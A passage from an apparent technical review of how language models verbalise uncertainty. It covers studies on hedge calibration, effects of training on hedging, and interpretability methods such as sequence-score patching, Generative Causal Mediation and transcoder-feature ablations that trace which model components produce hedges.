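| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

For every model, the predictions were worse on other datasets than on the same one, and for GPT-5 the error more than doubled. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have the most stable code, but its markers all stand for nearly the same confidence. If they average 0.8, a spread of 0.08 means a standard deviation of only about 0.06. Predicting 0.8 for every sentence would then be almost as accurate as using the code.

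The rank correlations are high, but much of the agreement comes from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. Leaving out unhedged sentences lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed it for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. So for most of the models with published before-and-after figures, the presence of a hedge is a more reliable sign of the model's uncertainty than the choice between "likely" and "possibly".

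The meaning of a marker also depended on the dataset's difficulty. For several models, the same marker went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6. "Likely" could therefore reflect more confidence on an easy dataset than on a hard one, so a reader would need to know the dataset to interpret the word.

A MetaFaith-style prompt reduced the spread between markers in all four models it was tried on, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the suspicion that such prompts mostly increase hedging without making the choice of hedge more informative, but it doesn't show that the prompt made the hedging less accurate for human readers.

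### Putting given numbers into words

A mismatch between a model's words and its confidence has at least two possible causes. The model may lack usable information about its own uncertainty, or it may have the information and choose the wrong words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil isolated the choice of words by giving models the uncertainty as numbers. The study therefore did not test whether models have usable information about their own uncertainty.

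Each prompt contained 100 estimates from a simulated forecasting system of the probability of an event, such as a flood next year. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The two judgments are separate, so estimates that cluster tightly around 30% describe an unlikely flood but a fairly certain forecast.

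The test covered nine models in six settings, from cancer diagnosis to restaurant recommendations. The main score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for leaving some phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored highest for likelihood, at 0.96, followed by Qwen3-32B at 0.78. GPT-5.4 also chose the same phrase for the same input every time. Its choices were close to expert interpretations of the phrases, with an average error of 0.08, while the other models' average errors were several times larger.

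No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty of the forecast, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the choice of words.

The test may explain part of this failure. For an event with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation of the simulated estimates ranged from about 2 to 7 percentage points. A careful person might call all of those forecasts "somewhat certain", but to score well the model has to use the full scale, up to "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored the same choices against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's result rose from 0.37 to 0.57. Performance is still weak, but the ceiling of 0.40 depends on the scoring rule.

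The result for likelihood is firmer, and at least for GPT-5.4 it narrows down why a model's wording might not match its uncertainty. A model that can reliably turn a given 75% into "likely" has the vocabulary to express a probability. If its wording still doesn't match its uncertainty about its own answers, the likelier causes are that it can't use that uncertainty while writing, or that training has taught it not to mention that uncertainty.

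### Whose reading counts

Even if a model uses its hedges consistently, they don't help a reader who interprets them differently. If a chat assistant answers a question about Palau with "perhaps Koror" at a confidence of 0.9 and the reader takes "perhaps" to mean 0.5, the reader will doubt an answer that the model gives almost every time. Such understatement seems to be common when researchers ask models to hedge. In the May 2026 study, the gap between a model's confidence and the confidence people inferred from its wording was largest for markers that models used at high confidence, where a large gap has to come mostly from wording that is too weak.

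A private code is easier to defend when software reads the reply, because a developer could build a table that converts each marker into a number and show users the number. But the table works only if markers keep their meaning across tasks and stand for clearly different levels of confidence. The 13 models did poorly on at least one of these. A developer who can sample the model repeatedly could measure its confidence directly instead of using the table.

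A hedge that people misread is still worth tracing inside the model if it has a stable association with the model's confidence. An internal signal of doubt could cause a model to write "perhaps" even if people misread the word, and a study that scored only the human reading might miss the connection. To inform users, a hedge has to match human readings. Researchers can report both the match with human readings and the association with confidence from the same samples.

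### Why training may discourage hedging

*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that models guess because benchmarks that count only correct answers give no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. The paper proposes penalising confident errors more heavily than expressions of uncertainty. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

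This arithmetic explains a lack of abstention better than a lack of hedging. If a benchmark checks only the name of the town, "Koror" and "Probably Koror" get the same mark, unless the judge model is biased against hedged answers. To reward the right degree of hedging, the score must depend on the wording. One option is to penalize each answer by the squared difference between its decisiveness and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.36 at a decisiveness of 0.95 and 0.24 at 0.6, the lowest possible.

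Direct evidence about training is more limited. Liu and colleagues tested published versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B from successive stages of training. The correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was 0.40 after training on example replies, −0.08 after further training on preferences between replies, and 0.14 in the final version. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.65 before the developers trained the model to follow instructions and −0.09 afterwards. These drops are consistent with a bias against hedged text like the one Zhou and colleagues found among human raters.

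However, with the best prompts, the faithfulness scores rose slightly over the Tulu stages, from 0.52 to 0.55, and from 0.53 to 0.60 for Llama. Later training may make models better at obeying a request to hedge without making them better at choosing which answers to hedge. The correlations are based on dataset averages for a few small models, and the same comparison for Qwen2.5 7B shows only a small drop, from 0.14 to 0.05.

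Developers now treat the problem as part of a model's honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration among the properties assessed and defines it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. PCWorld's *Claude Opus 4.8 is learning to say AI’s three hardest words* reported in May 2026 Anthropic's claim that its new model was more open about what it doesn't know and about having low confidence. Both the definition and the claim combine hedging with abstention, so a model could improve on them by saying "I don't know" more often, even if the answers it does give match its confidence no better than before.

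## Scoring a whole response inside the model

Comparing a model's wording with its confidence can show that the two don't match, but not which internal components produce the hedges. To look for those components, a researcher changes one activation at a time and measures whether the reply becomes more or less hedged. Scoring only the next token misses hedges later in the reply, so several methods score the whole reply.

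### Comparing two fixed replies

The closest substitute for a logit difference is a difference between two sequence scores, which are the log-probabilities of whole fixed replies. The researcher writes a hedged reply $r_h$ and a plain reply $r_p$ to a question $q$, runs both through the model by teacher forcing, and subtracts:

$$C = \log P(r_h \mid q) - \log P(r_p \mid q) .$$

Suppose the hedged reply to the Palau question scores −9.0 and the plain one −6.0 (invented numbers). The contrast is −3.0, so the plain reply is about 20 times as likely. The researcher then copies in an activation from a question the model usually answers with a hedge, and the scores become −7.5 and −6.5. The contrast is now −1.0, a shift of 2.0 nats towards hedging, and the plain reply is only 2.7 times as likely. The hedged reply's higher score accounts for 1.5 nats of that shift, so the patch did more than damage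 the model's ability to give the plain reply.

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, used this kind of score to study how two models read numbers off bar charts. They scored complete answers because a number may take several tokens. In one test, they changed the correct answer by changing a bar's height by one step of the axis. They then copied activations from the run on the original chart into the run on the altered one. They report the share of the original preference that each patch restored, calculated as in the Eiffel Tower example but with sequence-score contrasts instead of logit differences.

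Patching the image positions around the changed top of the bar restored 0.78 of the preference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.94 in InternVL3.5-8B. Patching the unchanged body of the bar restored 0.33 and 0.49.

They also tested whether one location affects the output through another. After swapping two entries in a chart's legend, they restored the original activations at the legend. Then, at a deeper layer, they set the activations at the series name in the question back to their values from the altered chart. This weakened the effect of restoring the legend activations. A researcher could use the same two steps to test whether an early sign of an unfamiliar topic leads to a hedge through a later activation.

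This method suits chart answers unusually well because the instructions asked for only an integer. A hedge can be worded in many ways, but a contrast between two fixed replies covers only one of them.

### What else can move the contrast

Suppose the replies in the Palau example were "The capital is probably the town of Ngerulmud." and "The capital is the town of Koror." Splitting the scores by parts of the sentence shows where the 2.0 nats came from:

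| Part of the reply | Hedged, before | Hedged, after | Plain, before | Plain, after | Change in contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is" | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| "probably" | −2.5 | −2.3 | | | 0.2 |
| "the town of" | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Name of the town | −4.0 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Total | −9.0 | −7.5 | −6.0 | −6.5 | 2.0 |

The patch mostly made the model more likely to name Ngerulmud rather than Koror, and it hardly affected "probably". A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that the patched component promotes hedging. This mistake is easy to make with sampled replies, because the model may hedge more often when it names the less familiar town.

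A minimal pair avoids most of the problem by changing only the hedge, as in "The capital is probably Koror." and "The capital is Koror." The scores for the town's name still don't cancel exactly, because the name follows different words in the two replies, so splitting the score by token is still worthwhile. One minimal pair tests only one hedge in one position, so a study of hedging in general needs many pairs, including some with late hedges such as "The capital is Koror, I think."

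Length also affects the score. Every extra token lowers a summed log-probability, so a longer hedged reply usually starts with a lower score than a plain one. This initial difference cancels when the researcher compares the contrast before and after a patch, but the effect of general damage to the model doesn't. If a patch lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats, a 15-token hedged reply loses 1.5 nats and a 5-token plain reply loses 0.5. The contrast falls by 1.0, even though the patch did nothing specific to hedging.

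Dividing each score by the number of tokens would fix this example but dilute the effect of changing a single word. In a reply of 50 tokens, a patch that raises the log-probability of "probably" by 1.0 changes the average by only 0.02. Averages can also favour long replies. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens near the end of a response have higher log-probabilities than those near the beginning.

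Comparing replies of equal length is safer. For example, the researcher could compare "The capital is probably Koror." with "The capital is currently Koror.", if each adverb is one token. A component that favours adverbs in general would then raise both scores. However, the plain reply now contains a word that the model might rarely use, which changes the comparison slightly.

A stricter control keeps the reply identical and varies only what comes before it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls this contrastive teacher forcing. The researchers generated one response under a neutral system prompt. They then ran the model on that response twice, using system prompts that described the speaker differently. They averaged the residual stream over the response tokens in each run and subtracted one average from the other. For hedging, one prompt could describe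 a speaker who is sure and the other a speaker who is unsure, with "The capital is Koror." as the response in both runs.

The resulting difference can't come from the words of the reply, but it could come from the system prompts, which differ in wording and sometimes in length. The method also shows only that the activations encode the description of the speaker. A separate test is needed to show whether the model would hedge as a result.

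### Generative Causal Mediation

In February 2026, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduced Generative Causal Mediation, a procedure built around sequence scores. It ranks attention heads by their effect on whole replies, then steers the highest-ranked heads to test whether the behaviour changes.

The experiments covered three behaviours: refusing a request, criticising a poem instead of flattering its author, and answering in verse. Each behaviour had 50 pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one pair, one prompt asked how to plant a flower and the other asked how to plant a bomb. In another, the same haiku came with either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku". In the verse pairs, one system prompt asked for prose and the other for verse. The model answered every prompt by greedy decoding, in about 128 tokens, and these answers became the reference replies.

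Let $p_o$ be the original prompt, such as the one asking for prose, and $r_o$ the model's reply to it. Let $p_c$ and $r_c$ be the contrasting prompt and reply. The researchers run the model on $p_o$, but replace one head's output $z_o$ with its output $z_c$ from the run on $p_c$. The head's indirect effect is

$$IE = \log P(r_c \mid p_o, z_o \leftarrow z_c) - \log P(r_o \mid p_o, z_o \leftarrow z_c) .$$

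This is the contrast after patching (−1.0 in the Palau example), not the shift (2.0). Both give the same ranking of heads, because the contrast before patching is the same for every head.

Patching every head separately is slow. With 50 prompts and 1,000 heads, the researcher must score 100,000 replies. A gradient gives an approximate answer much faster:

$$\widehat{IE} = \nabla_z \log \frac{P(r_c \mid p_o)}{P(r_o \mid p_o)} \cdot (z_c - z_o) .$$

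The gradient measures how sensitive the contrast is to each number in the head's output, and the other factor is the change that patching would make to that output. (The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) As with a logit difference, three runs per pair cover all heads. The approximation often correlates strongly with exact patching, though less so in the first and last layers. A third variant sets each head's output to zero, so it needs no contrasting prompt.

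To test the rankings, the researchers steered the chosen heads in SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. A steered reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for showing the behaviour, staying on topic and being fluent. For comparison, they also steered heads chosen at random and heads chosen by how well a linear probe on each one distinguished the two kinds of reply.

They steered in three ways: adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, overwriting each head's output with a scaled average, and training a small adjustment with a method called ReFT. The success rates below are averages over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

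| Setting | Exact patching | Gradient | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 27 settings | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, refusal, added difference | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| SOLAR, verse, added difference | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| OLMo, refusal, added difference | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| SOLAR, criticism, overwritten | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, verse, overwritten | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

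The gradient, which takes less computing time than exact patching, did as well on average. Setting heads to zero scored 0.26, no better than random choice. The abstract's claim that the method consistently outperforms probes is too strong. Probes had the highest average in 5 of the 27 settings and tied for it in 3 more, including one where every method scored zero.

The statistical tests are also less decisive than they seem. The main test treats 3,240 combinations of settings as separate observations, though they reuse the same 50 prompts for each behaviour. At least one variant of the method significantly beat a baseline in 94% of comparisons when steering added the average difference, but in 44% when it used ReFT. Counting the best of three variants also gives the method more chances to win than each baseline had.

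Successful steering is weak evidence that the chosen heads normally produce the behaviour. In the criticism task, steering a random 3% of heads succeeded on every prompt in the original dataset. Steering all heads worked about as well as steering the selected ones for some models and tasks, although it sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant. The smallest sets of selected heads also tended to cause the largest drops in MMLU scores, so careful selection didn't prevent side effects.

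The main tests used the same prompts used to rank the heads. On new datasets, the success rate fell to 10–30% for criticism, and was 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse.

None of the three tasks involved hedging. The refusal task came closest, because its judge assessed whether the steered reply "expresses more hesitation in answering the request". But a reply can show hesitation about helping without expressing doubt about any claim.

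If the method were applied to hedging, the choice of prompt pairs would affect which heads it found. One option is to ask the same question twice, adding "answer plainly" to one prompt and "say how unsure you are" to the other. The top heads might then be those that carry the instruction, which might play no part when the model hedges unprompted. The other option is to ask for the capitals of a familiar country and an obscure one, such as France and Palau. The model's own replies would then name different capitals, and heads that carry the country's name would rank highly.

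A researcher could avoid that by replacing the model's own replies with a minimal pair that fits the original question. For example, after copying an activation from the Palau run into the France run, the researcher would compare the scores of "It's probably Paris." and "It's Paris." The replies would be less natural, but the town's name would no longer dominate the result.

### One position at a time, or the whole sequence

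A summed score doesn't show where in the reply a component matters. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) instead scores each token of a factual answer separately. The researchers set each component's output to zero, measured how much this reduced the model's preference for each correct token, and ranked the components for that token. They then matched tokens in short answers with tokens in long ones, regardless of order, and compared the components that mattered for them.

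The same comparison could test whether different hedges share a mechanism. Suppose 10 components matter for "probably", 20 matter for "I think", and 8 matter for both. One of the paper's measures divides the overlap by the size of the smaller set, which gives 8/10, or 0.8. Another divides it by the number of components in either set, which gives 8/22, or 0.36. The first score is high because only 2 components matter for "probably" alone, and the second is lower because it also counts the 12 that matter for "I think" alone.

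Results for single positions can still be misleading when a hedge is a stock phrase. In "I'm not entirely sure", the components that matter for "sure" may only complete the phrase, and different components may have caused the model to begin it. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe a similar problem in methods that trace a reply back to words in the prompt. Those methods add up each token's direct dependence on the prompt but ignore the prompt's influence through earlier tokens in the reply.

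Scores tied to a fixed reply also ignore the other replies that the model could have written. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, sets out two measures that differ on this point. Both use the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities $P$ and the changed model's probabilities $P'$. The per-position version follows a reference reply $t^*$ and adds up the divergences for the next token along the way:

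$$D_{\text{position}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} KL\big(P(t_i \mid q, t^*_{<i}) \,\|\, P'(t_i \mid q, t^*_{<i})\big) .$$

The joint version compares the probabilities of entire replies. For a reply of two tokens, it is

$$D_{\text{joint}} = KL\big(P(t_1 \mid q) \,\|\, P'(t_1 \mid q)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{t_1 \sim P}\Big[KL\big(P(t_2 \mid q, t_1) \,\|\, P'(t_2 \mid q, t_1)\big)\Big] .$$

The expectation is an average over the first tokens that the original model would write. Longer replies add more terms of this kind.

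The earlier example with four opening words shows the difference. "It" began 55% of the replies, and an intervention reduced the share of those that hedged later from 40% to 10%. If the later hedge is treated as a single yes-or-no choice, the divergence at that choice is

$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} \approx 0.31 .$$

The joint measure weights this by 0.55, for a total of 0.17. The per-position measure is 0.31 if the reference reply begins with "It's Koror", but 0 if it begins with "Probably", because that reply never reaches the point where the intervention acts.

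According to Sun, the per-position measure captures local effects and can be computed exactly, while the joint measure captures dependencies across the sequence and has to be approximated. One way to approximate it is to sample replies from the original model, score each reply with and without the intervention, and average the differences in log-probability. But if the intervention introduces a hedge that the original model almost never writes, the samples will rarely contain it.

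Both measures rise with any change in the reply, such as a switch from Koror to Ngerulmud, and they rise whether hedging becomes more or less common. They are therefore better for checking whether a component affects a reply at all than for measuring hedging.

Gradients also need more care here than with a sequence-score contrast. Before any patch, the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Sun avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over five steps between the original activation and its replacement.

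### Using a probe as the target

The target doesn't have to be text. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, published in August, built attribution graphs that explain a probe's score instead of an output token. They call the method Concept-Targeted Attribution. For each concept, they computed a direction $\theta$ from the difference in average activations between 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts. The probe's score for a new text is

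$$S(x) = \theta \cdot x ,$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at the last token in a chosen layer. The graph then traces which transcoder features raised or lowered this number.

They made graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, along with ordinary graphs for the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two graphs. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

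| Concept | Probe score before | Probe-only features removed: score | Next token changed | Token-only features removed: score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

Removing the token-only features nearly always changed the next token but barely changed the probe's score. Removing the probe-only features changed the score much more and usually left the token the same, though for truthfulness the token changed in a quarter of cases. The score for reasoning started below zero, so this removal raised it towards zero.

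The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, except for truthfulness. The truthfulness probe was right only 55.2% of the time, and removing its about 11 features barely affected its score.

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing a token depend on separable mechanisms. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table, because they chose the probe-only features by leaving out everything that appeared in the token graph. Removing the features that appeared in both graphs lowered the toxicity score by 66.0, compared with 61.2 for the probe-only features, and changed the next token in 38% of cases for toxicity and 67% for truthfulness. The experiment also lacked a comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how often removing any few hundred features changes the next token.

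None of the four concepts is hedging, but the approach could help separate a model's internal doubt from its expression. A probe trained on the model's own uncertainty might give a high score during an unhedged answer, and the graph could show which features produced that score. The graph wouldn't show whether those features affect the wording. The toxicity and sentiment results show that many features behind a probe's score can have no effect on the next token.

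Probes can also respond to the topic of a text. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active for positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detected that the text was a review. Similarly, a hedging probe trained on obscure questions with hedged answers and familiar questions with plain ones could detect whether the question is obscure instead of whether the answer is hedged.

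The score also depends on where in the text a researcher reads the probe. At the end of the question, it can't reflect a hedge that depends on what the model writes later. Reading the probe at the end of the finished reply allows the score to reflect a trailing "I think", but the probe may only be detecting those words.

### Judging what the changed model writes

The most direct method is to change a component, let the model write complete replies, and have a judge score them. This needs no reference replies and catches hedges in any wording or position. In the example with four opening words, it would show the drop in hedging that the first-token scores did not show.

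Testing every head this way takes a lot of compute. With 1,000 heads, 50 questions and 10 replies per question, the model must write 500,000 replies and the judge must score them all. In *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, an earlier version of Generative Causal Mediation presented at a workshop in July 2025, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues noted that judgments also give only coarse feedback on an intervention's effect.

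Sampling noise makes small effects hard to detect. If 40% of 500 replies are hedged, the standard error of the hedging rate is about 2.2 percentage points, and the standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 3.1. A head that lowers hedging by 3 points would be indistinguishable from one that does nothing. Replies to the same question also tend to be similar, which makes the real uncertainty larger. A sequence score has no sampling noise for a given pair of replies, so it can detect much smaller changes.

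An ordinary gradient also can't trace the score back to each activation, because the sampled words and the judge's yes-or-no label change in jumps.

Scoring full replies reveals side effects of a patch that scoring fixed replies misses. A patch could improve the contrast between two reference replies while making both so unlikely that the model would write neither. The model might instead write gibberish, abstain or name a different town. The judge should therefore score fluency, relevance and the claim itself along with hedging.

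### Choosing a method

The table compares the compute needed to test 1,000 heads on 50 questions, with 10 sampled replies per question where a method needs them. Scoring a reply takes less compute than generating one because it needs only one run of the model.

| Method | Cost | Gradients | Late hedges | Reference replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-score contrast | 100,000 scored replies, or a few hundred runs with gradients | Yes | Only those in the chosen replies | A matched hedged and plain reply for each question |
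| Generative Causal Mediation | The same for ranking, plus judged replies to test the heads | Yes | Only those in the model's two replies | The model's own replies to paired prompts |
| Per-position divergence | 50,000 scored replies | Yes, averaged over several steps | Only along the reference reply | One for each question |
| Joint divergence | 500,000 scored replies | Difficult over many possible replies | Those in the sampled replies, mixed with other changes | None written in advance |
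| Attribution to a probe | One graph per question, plus a trained probe and transcoder | Yes | Depends on where the probe is read | None, but the probe needs labeled examples |
| Judging full replies | 500,000 written and judged replies | No | Yes | None |

Contrasting sequence scores on minimal pairs is the best way to find which components favour a particular hedge over a plain answer. Generative Causal Mediation suits broader questions, such as which heads carry a cautious style that a prompt can switch on, because the model's own replies contain many expressions of that style. It works less well for short factual answers, where a difference in content can easily outweigh a single hedge.

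Per-position scores can show whether a component acts before or after the model names the town. The joint divergence can reveal effects on replies the researcher didn't think to write down, but the researcher must then read some of those replies to find out what changed. Attribution to a probe is used to find what produces an internal sign of doubt, whether or not the model expresses it.

Only judged replies can show directly that the model hedges less often, so they are a sensible choice for the final test. A researcher could use gradients on a varied set of minimal pairs to select 20 of the 1,000 heads. Testing these one at a time would take 10,000 replies instead of 500,000. Testing 20 randomly chosen heads as well would take another 10,000 and show whether the selected heads matter more than others. The gradient selection would still miss heads that affect only hedges absent from the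 minimal pairs, so the pairs should include late hedges and longer phrases from the start.

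## What one-token studies have found

Several studies of uncertainty inside language models use prompts that restrict the reply so tightly that its next token shows whether the model commits to a claim. For those prompts, researchers can validly score that one token instead of the whole reply. Depending on the prompt, the token separates a hedge from a plain claim, gives a requested confidence level, or separates an answer from an abstention.

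### Choosing between "is" and "might"

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on short logic stories. In one story, a room contains a yellow, a white and a black case, and one of them holds a stamp. One version rules out the white and black cases, so the stamp must be in the yellow one. The other version rules out only the black case, so the stamp could be in the yellow or the white one. Both versions end with the question "Is the stamp in the yellow case?"

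The researchers prefilled the reply with "The stamp", so the model had to continue with a verb. "Is" commits to the claim, and "might" or "could" hedges it. The prefill fixes the subject of the claim and the usual position of the hedge. The two versions of the story differ in only one premise, so an unfamiliar topic can't explain why the model hedges one and not the other. A reply can still hedge after "is", as in "The stamp is probably in the yellow case", so the researchers had Claude Haiku label the finished replies to measure how often the model hedged.

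The researchers used the same 450 stories, 300 open and 150 settled, with two other prompts. In one, they told the model to answer "I don't know" if the answer couldn't be determined. In the other, they asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5 and counted any score below 5 as uncertain. The model consistently expressed certainty about the settled stories. It also expressed certainty about 14% of the open stories with the verbal prompt, 27% with the abstention prompt and 80% with the numeric prompt.

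The 14% error rate excludes 61 of the 300 replies to open stories. In 44 of these replies, the model hedged and then listed the possible places, and in the other 17 it repeated the story's conditions. Counting the 44 as hedged, as most listeners would, lowers the error rate to about 12%. The rate also depends on which stories are used, because the model replied correctly much less often to two of the story templates than to the rest.

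The 80% is harder to interpret because the prompt asks how confident the model is "about the answer to the yes/no question" before the model has given one. A score of 5 could mean the model is certain that the stamp is in the yellow case, or certain that the question has no definite answer. This ambiguity may explain some of the apparent overconfidence.

These stories also involve a different kind of uncertainty from the Palau question. The prompt contains everything relevant, so a model can assign full confidence to the claim that the stamp might be in the yellow case, whereas doubt about Palau's capital comes from what the model learned in training. The results apply to hedges about facts only if the model uses the same internal features for both kinds of uncertainty.

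### Certainty as the default

To find out which features decide between the two wordings, Mazzaccara and colleagues examined transcoder features in layers 20 to 29. They looked for features that met two conditions. The feature had to be more active for one kind of story than for the other, and it had to push the next token in the matching direction. They measured the push with a contrast between two pairs of words:

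$$T = \frac{x_{\text{is}} + x_{\text{did}}}{2} - \frac{x_{\text{might}} + x_{\text{could}}}{2},$$

where each $x$ is a logit. Using both conditions excludes features that respond to open stories without affecting the wording, and features that favour "might" in every story.

Most of the activity in both kinds of story came from features about equally active in each. The push towards "might" and "could" came mostly from features specific to open stories, and 15 of these accounted for half of the direct push. Features specific to settled stories contributed almost nothing to the choice of "is".

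The researchers then weakened the top 20 uncertainty features on open stories that the model had answered correctly. The share of correct replies fell to 69%, 39% and 16% with the features at 75%, 50% and 25% of their normal activity, and to 0% with them switched off. Switching off the top 20 certainty features had no effect on settled stories, and weakening random features had no effect on either kind of story.

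Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default and that uncertainty is a "sparse override", meaning that a few dedicated features must become active to produce a hedge. The errors fit this account, because when the model wrongly wrote "is" or "did", only 44% of the 2,302 features specific to open stories were active, and those were weaker than usual.

Part of the asymmetry may come from English, though. A plain claim can follow "The stamp" with an ordinary verb such as "is", while a hedge requires a less common word such as "might". Features that promote "might" should therefore be easier to isolate than features that promote "is", even in a model that isn't overconfident. Comparing "definitely" with "possibly" would be a fairer test, because both add a word to the plain claim.

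### Boosting the same features elsewhere

If the 20 uncertainty features encode something more general than a preference for "might", strengthening them should also change other expressions of doubt. Mazzaccara and colleagues tripled the features' activity on the open stories that the model had got wrong, which corrected 32 of 34 errors. The first row of the table is calculated from their counts.

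| Expected reply to open stories | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| "Might" or "could", in English | 86% | 99% |
| The same, in Chinese | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| The same, in Italian | 43.9% | 57.2% |
| "I don't know" | 72.7% | 82.7% |
| A score below 5 | 19.7% | 20.0% |

The boost turned 30 of the 82 abstention errors into "I don't know", which contains neither "might" nor "could". It also helped in two languages that were not used to choose the features. These results suggest that the features don't depend entirely on particular words.

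The boost repaired only 1 of the 241 numeric errors. The researchers attribute this to saturation, since the model gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95, which left little room for movement. But the verbal errors also started from an extreme position, and the boost raised the average probability of an uncertain word from 0.11 to 0.95, a change of about 5.0 in the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An equal change in the other direction would lower the probability of a 5 from 0.95 to about 0.11. Averages can hide differences between stories, but the features seem to have much less influence on the digits than on the verbs. A study that used the numeric score as its target could therefore miss features that control hedging.

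The researchers boosted the features only where they already knew the model was wrong. Repairing errors is easier than making hedges depend more closely on the evidence. The table doesn't show the effect of leaving the boost on all the time, which might also change "is" to "might be" in a correct sentence such as "The stamp is in the yellow case".

### A direction for a word or for a reason

A study of simple rules shows why tests with other words and languages are necessary. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three open models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", with eight examples. They also swapped the two words, so that each could go with a true or a false condition. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and language, copying the activation from one middle layer transferred the truth of the condition, regardless of which word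 went with it.

Thavarasa and Sukumar then trained a small set of directions, at a later layer, to switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". The directions worked almost perfectly on that pair but had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl". In one of the models, directions trained on two pairs at once worked perfectly on both but still failed on "fox" and "owl". If they hadn't tested "fox" and "owl", Thavarasa and Sukumar would have concluded that they had found a general mechanism for choosing the answer.

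A direction that separates "is" from "might" could also be specific to those words. The uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B passed part of this test by affecting "I don't know". But many of the influential ones have labels such as "variations of could" and "say may" in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model features. The set probably includes both features for particular words and features for something more abstract.

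The closest test to ordinary hedging used 140 questions about whether something is possible, half about likely events and half about unlikely ones. Mazzaccara and colleagues set the 20 features to the levels seen in the stories, or to multiples of those levels, while the model wrote full replies. Claude Haiku then rated how certain each reply sounded. The ratings shifted from "somewhat certain" towards uncertain, and for unlikely events stronger boosts shifted more replies.

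However, the changes in wording are only partly hedges. For "Could someone start a fire using kindling?", the reply changed from "someone can" to "someone could", which repeats the verb in the question. Asked about chopping a carrot with a sword, the model replaced "it's certainly possible" with a remark that the scenario was unusual and impractical. That is a different claim, and the model could make it with full commitment. A judge's rating of the whole reply can't separate a change in the claim from a change in hedging.

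All these results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The researchers note that larger model size and step-by-step reasoning both reduce overconfidence, so the balance between certain and uncertain features may differ in current systems.

### Ten confidence classes with different first words

Researchers can also make one token informative by asking the model to rate its confidence after it answers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. They showed the model a question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

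They adapted the classes from an earlier prompt so that each began with a different token. If the list had contained both "Very likely" and "Very unlikely", the first token couldn't have distinguished them. With unique first tokens, a single run shows which class the model will choose and how strongly it favours that class. The score is

$$\Delta = z_{y^*} - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \neq y^*} z_k ,$$

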